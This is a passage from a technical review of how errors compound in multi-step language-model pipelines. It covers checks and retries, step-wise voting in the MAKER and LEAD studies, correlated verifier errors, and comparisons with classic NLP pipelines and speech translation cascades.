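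More retries cannot lower α. If a check rejects 50 of 100 candidates and accepts 49 right ones and 1 wrong one, the first candidate to pass has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, whether it was the first attempt or the twelfth. Extra attempts only reduce the chance that the task stops because no candidate passed. Lowering α requires a better model or a better check.

In the paper's hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all candidates, each step allows 12 attempts, and α is 0.0002. All 12 attempts at a step fail about once in 4,000 times, and the bound is about 0.956. The loop could use up to 1,200 attempts, but it needs fewer than 200 on average. If α is 0.01 instead, the bound falls to about 0.36, and even unlimited retries would raise it only to 0.37. Most of these failures would also be silent, because a task that accepts a wrong result can carry on to a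 wrong answer, whereas one that runs out of attempts visibly stops.

Longer chains need a more precise check. To guarantee success in 95 percent of runs, α has to be below about 1 in 2,000 for 100 steps and 1 in 20,000 for 1,000 steps. A stricter check may also reject more right candidates. In this loop, a false rejection mainly leads to another attempt, whereas a parent that replaces the subanswers it rejects can turn right ones into wrong ones. But if ρ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, each step would need ten attempts on average instead of two, and the limit on attempts would have to rise from 12 to 79 to keep the same chance of finding an acceptable candidate.

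The paper's experiments combine 500 mathematics problems into 250 pairs, but they do not test the bound, because the second problem in each pair doesn't need the answer to the first. The main score counts right answers to the second problem regardless of the result on the first, and the procedure continues even when it fails to select a first answer.

In a separate arithmetic experiment, the smallest DeepSeek model tested got only 8 percent of three-digit additions in base 7 right on its first attempt, but 98 percent of the problems had at least one right answer among 32 attempts. Retries can therefore fix a step that the model rarely gets right, provided that the check recognizes the right answer. They couldn't help with base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits, because the model never produced a right answer.

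### Voting on each of a million steps

If no check is available for a step, a pipeline can ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built a system called MAKER that does this at every step (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with a step accuracy of 0.999 would have a 37 percent chance of completing the first thousand moves without an error.

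Each call in MAKER makes a single move. The prompt gives the rules, a known strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. The model writes the next move and the resulting positions, which go to the next call. MAKER keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. Let p be the probability that a single sample is right. In the worst case, all the wrong samples agree with one another, and the right answer wins with probability

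1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If p is 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead k makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer. A lead of three votes gives roughly one wrong decision in a million, so the whole puzzle would be solved correctly about 34 percent of the time. A lead of four raises that to 99 percent. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

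Voting is this cheap only when each call writes very few moves. If a call had to write 100 moves, a sample would be a correct vote only if all 100 were right, which happens 37 percent of the time when p is 0.99. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Before counting votes, MAKER also rejects any response that reaches 750 tokens or has the wrong format, because both tend to occur when the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but rejecting both kinds of response reduced how often the first two votes on a step were both wrong. If errors were independent, this should have happened on one or two steps at most, but it happened much more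 often when a program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them.

The format test in MAKER's published code also rejects any set of positions that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. This exact but partial check supplemented the voting.

Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and requiring a lead of three votes at each step. This took more than three million calls, since every step needed at least three. They had chosen the model by measuring each candidate's error rate on a sample of steps and calculating its expected total cost. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest expected total of the proprietary models they compared, although it was not the cheapest per token or the most accurate. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost even less, but the service that ran it was less reliable. They ran the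 full puzzle only once, so the success rate is unknown.

One move needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it, the model misidentified the top disk on a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These answers broke the rule against placing a larger disk on a smaller one, so a few lines of code could have rejected them immediately.

MAKER's success depended on a strategy that already divided the task into tiny steps, and on errors that rarely coincided. In two test runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong in both. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version that splits a problem by itself and votes on the splits as well as the answers. It solved all the five-digit by five-digit multiplications and 95 percent of the six-digit ones. They describe this work as preliminary.

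### When one step is usually wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested step-by-step voting on a less uniform puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of cells has red checkers at one end, the same number of blue checkers at the other, and one empty cell between them. The player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. As in MAKER, the prompt gave the strategy and each call made one move. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved with each method, including LEAD, which Pushkin and Abbé propose.

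| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |

Voting helped, but it still failed on most Checkers Jumping puzzles of 168 moves, although MAKER had completed more than a million moves of Hanoi. The total number of steps mattered less than how errors were spread across them. On Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any single move was at most about 8 percent. In Checkers Jumping, it almost never got most moves wrong, but there were a few moves it got wrong more than half the time.

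When most samples agree on the same wrong move, requiring a larger lead makes the right move less likely to win the vote. If a single sample is right 40 percent of the time and the wrong samples all agree, the right move wins 23 percent of the time with a required lead of three votes, and less than 2 percent of the time with a lead of ten. Since later calls see only the current position, one such error can ruin the whole run.

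Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspect responses would solve this, because a model may be confidently wrong. But they found that the main error on the hardest moves was miscounting a long run of identical checkers, which made the board one cell too short or too long. A program that counted the checkers, much as MAKER's code accounts for the disks, would reject such a board and let the model try again. Pushkin and Abbé did not test this, since they aimed to measure what models can do without outside tools, but they suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent the error.

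LEAD first gets several independent answers from the model for each move, and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves from the current position and eight from the position one move earlier. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining sequences.

Starting earlier helps because some moves are difficult mainly when the model starts with them. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, 74 percent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. When Pushkin and Abbé removed the votes that began from different starting positions, o4-mini's success with 12 checkers fell from 56 to 4 percent.

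In most of the tests with o4-mini and GPT-5.2, LEAD used about four to six times as many tokens as ordinary voting. It can also fail in a similar way, because it accepts a wrong move without looking ahead if the first answers all agree on it. This happened so often for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers from 17 to 70. LEAD then used about 21 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

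### Where a check gets its information

An exact checker is a program that tests a result against a rule or a known value. It does not share the model's errors, so it can have a very low α, but only for the properties it tests. For example, a program that tests whether a Hanoi move is legal would accept a legal move that leads away from the solution. The handoff checks in the financial pipeline were unusually effective because the program already had the correct figures.

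A check against retrieved documents can catch an error in the model's memory, since the documents do not depend on that memory. But a model usually has to find and read those documents, and a wrong subanswer such as "George II" can misdirect the search. The check therefore needs evidence for the earlier subanswer as well as the latest one.

A second model can check a result when there are no documents or rules to test it against, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, though some agreement is inevitable when a question has only a few options. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model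 was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote often rejected a correct answer. The paper concludes that more reliable answers will require better models or grounding the answers in sources.

Using a checker and generator from different developers should reduce their shared errors somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. But more accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often. Replacing a weak checker with a stronger one may therefore improve judgements overall, but the stronger checker may also share more errors with a strong generator.

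Repeated samples of one model share even more errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) had models make judgments such as whether evidence supported a claim or whether a mathematical solution was correct. It then sampled the same model repeatedly, with some randomness in its word choice. The estimated correlation between the samples' errors had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, where 1 means the samples err together. A majority vote of three samples reduced the average loss, which penalizes wrong decisions, by only 0.001.

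In MAKER, by contrast, the errors were of a different kind, and repeated samples rarely made the same one. GPT-4.1 mini could carry out almost every Hanoi move and made only occasional slips, which vary from one sample to the next. A model may misjudge a claim because it misunderstands the subject, and asking again doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a study of models that check mathematical solutions step by step, draws the same distinction. It reports that majority voting lowered one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores on altered solutions from 76 to 32 percent. If that score is a plain accuracy, voting alone cannot explain the drop. The vote was wrong on 68 percent of items, and at most half the samples for each of those items can have been right. Even if every sample was right on the other items, the samples' average accuracy could not have exceeded 66 percent.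 Something else probably differed between the two conditions, such as how the model generated its answers.

### Why more votes and checks stop helping

A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n votes have an average correlation of γ between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6. However many votes we add, the total can't exceed 1/γ, which is 3.3 in this case. The paper also tested an obvious remedy, which was to give each attempt at a competition mathematics problem a different strategy, such as working backwards. It did not help. In LEAD, by contrast, votes from different starting positions helped a great deal, perhaps because they changed the problem that the model faced and not just the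 instructions.

The formula measures how much the result of a vote varies, not how often it is wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large majority vote still converges on the truth if shared influences never push the voters' accuracy below one half. On some questions, such as the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, most voters give the same wrong answer. Voting can't correct these errors, so with many samples the remaining error rate is the share of such questions.

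Repeated checks have a similar limit. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models a pipeline that returns an answer only if several checks all accept it. In one calculation, half the answers are right before any checking. Each check accepts every right answer and catches 70 percent of the wrong ones on average. Some wrong answers are harder to catch than others, so two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The table shows the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong.

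| Number of checks | If the checks were independent | With correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 1.8 |

The first check removes the errors that are easy to catch, so the errors left for later checks are mostly ones the first was likely to miss. The three handoff checks in the financial pipeline showed the same pattern. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the size of the effect in real pipelines depends on correlations that still need to be measured. He argues for measuring them on the generator's own errors rather than planted ones.

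If a check never catches certain errors, repeating it cannot lower α below a fixed level. If a model has a step accuracy of 0.95, and the check accepts every correct result but never catches one in ten of the model's errors, about 0.5 percent of accepted results will be wrong however often the check runs. A chain of 100 steps will then be free of errors about 59 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent without checks. Raising that to 95 percent would require a check that misses no more than about 1 in 100 of the model's errors.

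Adding checks can do harm if they sometimes reject right answers. A checker might usually reject correct code written in an unusual style but almost always accept a few wrong programs because they look conventional. Each further check then removes a larger share of the right answers than of the remaining wrong ones. In Han's example, a check accepts 67 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The first check raises the share of right answers among those accepted, but that share eventually falls towards zero as checks are added. Han recommends using a different kind of check, such as a different model family, a tool or an outside source of evidence, instead of repeating the same kind.

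## Comparison with error cascades in classic language-processing pipelines

Language-processing systems passed imperfect results from step to step long before developers built pipelines from large language models. In a classic pipeline, each step is a separate program, usually trained on text labelled by hand. The first step splits the text into words. A *part-of-speech tagger* then labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and a *parser* works out how the words fit together grammatically. Later steps use these results for tasks that depend more on meaning, such as *named-entity recognition*, which finds the names of people, places and companies, and *semantic role labelling*, which works out who did what to whom.

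An error at one step in this sequence can cause errors at later steps. In "George III issued the proclamation", if the tagger labelled "issued" as an adjective, the parser could miss the verb, and the role labeller would then have no event to connect with George III. Gold substitution suits these pipelines well because the hand-labelled text contains the right output for every step.

### Imperfect steps that improve the result

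*Cascaded Grammatical Relation Assignment* (Buchholz, Veenstra and Daelemans, 1999) tested a pipeline whose last step finds how words relate to a verb, for example as its subject, its object, or the time of the action. Earlier steps group words into *chunks*, such as "the dollar" or "in New York", and label some of the chunks as expressions of time, place and so on. The table shows the last step's F1 scores on newspaper text. F1 combines the share of reported relations that are right with the share of true relations that are found.

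| Input to the last step | Automatic chunks and labels | Hand-made chunks and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Words and parts of speech only | 49.1 | – |
| With noun chunks | 60.4 | – |
| With all chunks | 69.3 | 77.2 |
| With all chunks and time and place labels | 71.2 | 83.5 |

Every added step improved the result, including the one that assigns time and place labels, which scored only 73.5. Those labels raised the score for time relations from 48.3 to 63.3. Under the product rule, adding such a weak step should lower the score, but the rule assumes that one wrong input makes the output wrong. Here the last step also receives the words, their parts of speech and their neighbours, so a wrong label is only one of many clues.

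Using hand-made chunks and labels raised the final score by 12.3 points, so inherited errors had lowered it. The score was still 16.5 points short of perfect, so the last step's own errors accounted for more of the shortfall than inherited errors did.

A wrong chunk can do more harm than a wrong label. The last step uses only one word from each chunk, usually the final one, which helps cut the word pairs it has to evaluate from about 350,000 to 149,000. If an earlier step merges two phrases into one chunk, the last step can no longer use the main word of the first phrase.

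### Errors that pile up without spreading

A pipeline can also fail badly when few errors spread from one step to another. *When it's all piling up* (Caselli, Vossen and colleagues, 2015) analysed a pipeline of ten modules that builds a timeline of events involving a given company or aircraft. Each module did about as well on its own benchmark as the best systems of the time, but the whole pipeline had an F1 score of only 7.1 out of 100.

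To find out why, they traced the errors in the timelines for Airbus, Boeing and two of their aircraft back to the modules responsible. Of 178 missing events, 39 were missing because the pipeline had not detected the event, 36 because it had not linked a phrase such as "the aircraft" to the right name, and 23 because of errors in semantic role labelling. Wrong part-of-speech tags caused only eight of the 39 detection failures.

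The Airbus timeline should have contained 60 events. The role labeller detected 54 of them and gave 41 the right roles, but only 22 of those 41 reached the timeline. In 11 of the 19 lost cases, other modules failed to connect an explicit mention with Airbus. In the other eight, the company's role was only implied by the rest of the sentence or by earlier ones.

Losses multiply across modules because an event reaches the timeline only if every module handles it correctly. But most of the errors came after the basic early steps, so a better tagger would have helped very little. Replacing one module's output with gold annotations can make that module look unimportant, because if two modules mishandle the same event, correcting only one of them still leaves the event missing.

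### Mistakes inside a parser

A parser can itself be a long chain of decisions. *Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning* (Lê and Fokkens, 2017) studies parsers that read a sentence from left to right and link its words through small decisions, about two per word, which they never revise.

One of their examples contains the words "waves hit stocks themselves on the Big Board". The parser linked "stocks" to "hit" too early, so it could no longer link "themselves" to "stocks". It then linked "on" to "themselves" instead of to "hit". The first mistake didn't force this second one, but it changed the information the parser used for its next decisions, much as self-conditioning does in a language model.

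To count propagated errors, Lê and Fokkens parsed each sentence repeatedly, correcting one more wrong decision each time, until the parse was correct. If a sentence had five wrong decisions and correcting three was enough, they counted the other two as propagated. Of the 5,177 wrong decisions in the test set, 1,399 (27 percent) were propagated. On average, each wrong decision led directly to about 1.4 wrong links.

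Earlier evidence was less direct. McDonald and Nivre observed in 2007 that parsers are less accurate on longer sentences, and argued that error propagation was the reason. But longer sentences may also be harder in other ways, and any curve of accuracy against depth has the same weakness.

In 2015, Ng and Curran corrected wrong links in the finished structure, one type of error at a time, to find out which types lead to others. According to Lê and Fokkens, this gives a more detailed classification than their own method. But the method can't show how two errors of the same type affect each other, because it corrects both at once.

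### Hebrew words that split in several ways

Early errors do the most damage when they change the units that later steps work with. Written Hebrew omits most vowels and often joins several words into one. *What's Wrong with Hebrew NLP?* (Tsarfaty, Seker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a four-letter word that can mean "orbit", "the coffee" or "her perimeter". A pipeline has to choose one of these before it parses the sentence, but it often needs the sentence's structure to choose correctly.

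If the first step chooses "orbit", the parser receives one noun instead of an article and a noun. The parser then cannot produce the right structure, so its recovery rate for this error is zero. Tsarfaty and colleagues attribute the poor performance of standard pipelines on Hebrew mainly to such irreversible errors. The same pipelines work well for English, where splitting a text into words is much easier.

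### Remedies

One remedy is to pass on several possible outputs instead of one. In 2006, Finkel, Manning and Ng modeled the whole pipeline as a Bayesian network. In each run, every step randomly sampled one of its possible outputs, based on the sample from the step before. After many runs, the system chose the most common final output.

Suppose the first step gives "orbit" a probability of 0.55 and "the coffee" 0.45. The parser's most probable structure has a probability of 0.5 if the word is "orbit" and 0.9 if it is "the coffee". A pipeline that passes on only the best guess would choose "orbit", which has a joint probability with its structure of about 0.28. The joint probability for "the coffee" and its structure is about 0.41, so that pair would appear more often among the samples.

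Sampling doesn't help when a step assigns high probability to a wrong output, because almost every sample then contains the same error. It also requires many runs. *Syntactic Scaffolds for Semantic Structures* (Swayamdipta, Thomson and colleagues, 2018) cites this work as an example of remedies that need too much computation to be practical.

A less demanding option is to train later steps on the faulty inputs they will actually receive. A step trained only on hand-made labels may learn to rely on them too heavily, so Buchholz and colleagues planned to train their programs on automatically produced chunks. Lê and Fokkens did something similar with *reinforcement learning*. During training, their parser tried out its own decisions, including wrong ones, and received a reward for each correct link in the result.

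| Training | Wrong decisions | Propagated | Propagated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5,177 | 1,399 | 27.0 |
| Reinforcement, correct decisions only | 4,410 | 1,124 | 25.5 |
| Reinforcement, the parser's own decisions | 4,345 | 992 | 22.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the change in training method rather than from practice with mistakes. The version trained only on correct decisions made 767 fewer errors than the standard parser, and practice with its own decisions removed another 65. Practice contributed more to reducing error propagation, accounting for about a third of the total drop.

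*Joint inference* makes two linked decisions together. The Hebrew system of Tsarfaty and colleagues gives the parser every way of splitting each word that its dictionary allows, and the parser searches for the best combination of word splits and sentence structure. Evidence from the sentence can then rule out "orbit". But the parser can't choose a split that the dictionary doesn't offer, so unfamiliar words remain a problem.

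The most radical remedy is an *end-to-end* model, which produces the final output without passing on any intermediate result. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on grammar and meaning together, then used only the part that predicts meaning. The model benefits from having learned grammar but never produces a parse, so parsing errors can't carry over into its output. It beat the previous best results by 3.6 and 1.1 F1 points on two semantic role labelling datasets, and by 0.6 points on linking phrases that refer to the same thing.

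### Speech translation, with and without a transcript

Speech translation researchers still compare pipelines directly with end-to-end models. The pipeline, called a *cascade*, transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, so a misheard name can become a mistranslated one. The transcript also leaves out tone of voice, which may affect the meaning. An end-to-end model translates directly from the audio. The newest systems, *speech language models*, are language models that accept audio.

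*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 cascades with four older end-to-end systems and six speech language models, on 16 benchmarks and 13 language pairs. Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the most recent speech language models matched or beat them in some settings. The older end-to-end systems did worse than both.

This fits other results from 2025. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) reports that its end-to-end models did worse than a cascade on English-to-German speech translation. Cascades do well partly because they have more training data. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task* (2025) points out that transcribed speech and translated text are both plentiful, while speech paired with translations is scarce. Two accurate steps can therefore beat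 one less accurate step, even though errors from the first carry into the second.

Several results from 2026 favour systems that don't use a transcript. In *NaijaS2ST*, the best end-to-end system and Google's Gemini 3.1 both beat a cascade on Nigerian languages, and in *Ti-Audio*, a speech language model for Tibetan beat the cascades it was compared with. Both papers suggest error propagation as the reason, but a weak translation step can also make a cascade perform worse. When *NaijaS2ST* kept the same transcription system and changed only the translation model, one quality score for Yorùbá fell from 50.6 to 35.5.

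*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) covers systems that also speak the translation aloud. For translation into English, a speech language model had a text quality score of 0.880, compared with 0.861 for a two-stage cascade and 0.852 for a three-stage one. The difference between 0.880 and 0.861 may not be an effect of depth. In the two-stage cascade, one model translates the speech directly into text, and the second only reads the text aloud. If the score applies to the text before it is spoken, as its name suggests, then transcription errors cannot explain that difference.

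Replacing the automatic transcript with a human one is a more direct test. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026), human transcripts gave the best results for open-source cascades, as expected, but commercial models did better with automatic transcripts in all eight languages, possibly because human transcripts keep the hesitations and false starts that speech recognition often leaves out. The most accurate intermediate output is therefore not always the most useful for the next step, and substituting gold outputs can underestimate how well a pipeline would do with better-suited inputs.

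### Which kind of pipeline should compound errors faster

None of these studies ran a classic pipeline and a language model pipeline on the same task with the same measure. Their percentages also measure different things. The parser's 27 percent is the share of wrong decisions that resulted from earlier ones, while the financial pipeline's main results are survival rates. The comparison must therefore rest on differences in design, supported by experiments that each tested only one kind of pipeline.

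Steps in classic pipelines pass on labels from a fixed list, while language model steps often pass on free text. Text can be ambiguous or leave out a detail that the next step needs, so errors should compound faster in text pipelines when exact content matters. The best evidence comes from Suau and colleagues' experiment with arithmetic expressions, where models recovered far more expressions from a structured notation than from word problems. The experiment compared two formats within language model pipelines, so developers can avoid much of the loss by having the steps exchange structured data.

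Both classic pipelines and language model pipelines vary in whether later steps can see the original input. Later steps in a classic text pipeline usually still receive the words, which is why weak labels could help in the 1999 study, but the translation step in a speech cascade does not receive the audio. Among language model pipelines, the last step in the MuSiQue audit could return to the passages after a wrong subanswer, while the later agents in the financial pipeline could not see the filings. Errors should compound faster in either kind of pipeline when later steps lack access to the source. But the evidence is indirect, because the MuSiQue and financial pipelines also differed in their tasks and in whether the errors were natural or planted.

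Most pipelines of either kind pass on a single best guess, so neither kind handles uncertainty better by default. A classic step can often list its possible outputs with their probabilities, because there are few enough of them. Passing on that list should make errors compound more slowly, as the joint Hebrew system suggests. A language model can express doubt in words, which has some effect. Pagadala and colleagues' models repeated hedged wrong answers less often than confident ones. But a hedge such as "My best guess is George II" still leaves out the other candidate, George III.

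It is less clear which kind of pipeline benefits more from its training. A classic step trained only on hand-made labels has had no faulty inputs in training, so errors should compound faster there than in a pipeline retrained on its own outputs. General-purpose language models are trained on plenty of flawed text, but usually not on the typical mistakes of the preceding step. Research on planted errors suggests that this matters, because models trained to correct such errors did not reliably learn to correct their own. When Lê and Fokkens' parser was trained on its own mistakes, the share of propagated errors fell, but only by a few points.

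The clearest advantage of language models is general knowledge. In the timeline pipeline, one module could classify "Ford" as a person while another linked it to the car company and a third gave it the role of a vehicle. Caselli and colleagues explain that most such modules cannot detect the conflict. In 20 other cases, linking a phrase such as "the aircraft" to the right name required knowledge that the pipeline lacked, for example that an Airbus A380 is an aircraft. Language models have such knowledge, so errors that conflict with common knowledge should compound more slowly in a language model pipeline. In Jamshidi and colleagues' study, models corrected one another's answers, which is consistent with this.

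But models don't always use the information they have, as Yang and colleagues' tests with faulty tools showed. When a company's figures are wrong but plausible, a language model without the filings has little basis for detecting the error, much like the Hebrew parser that receives "orbit".
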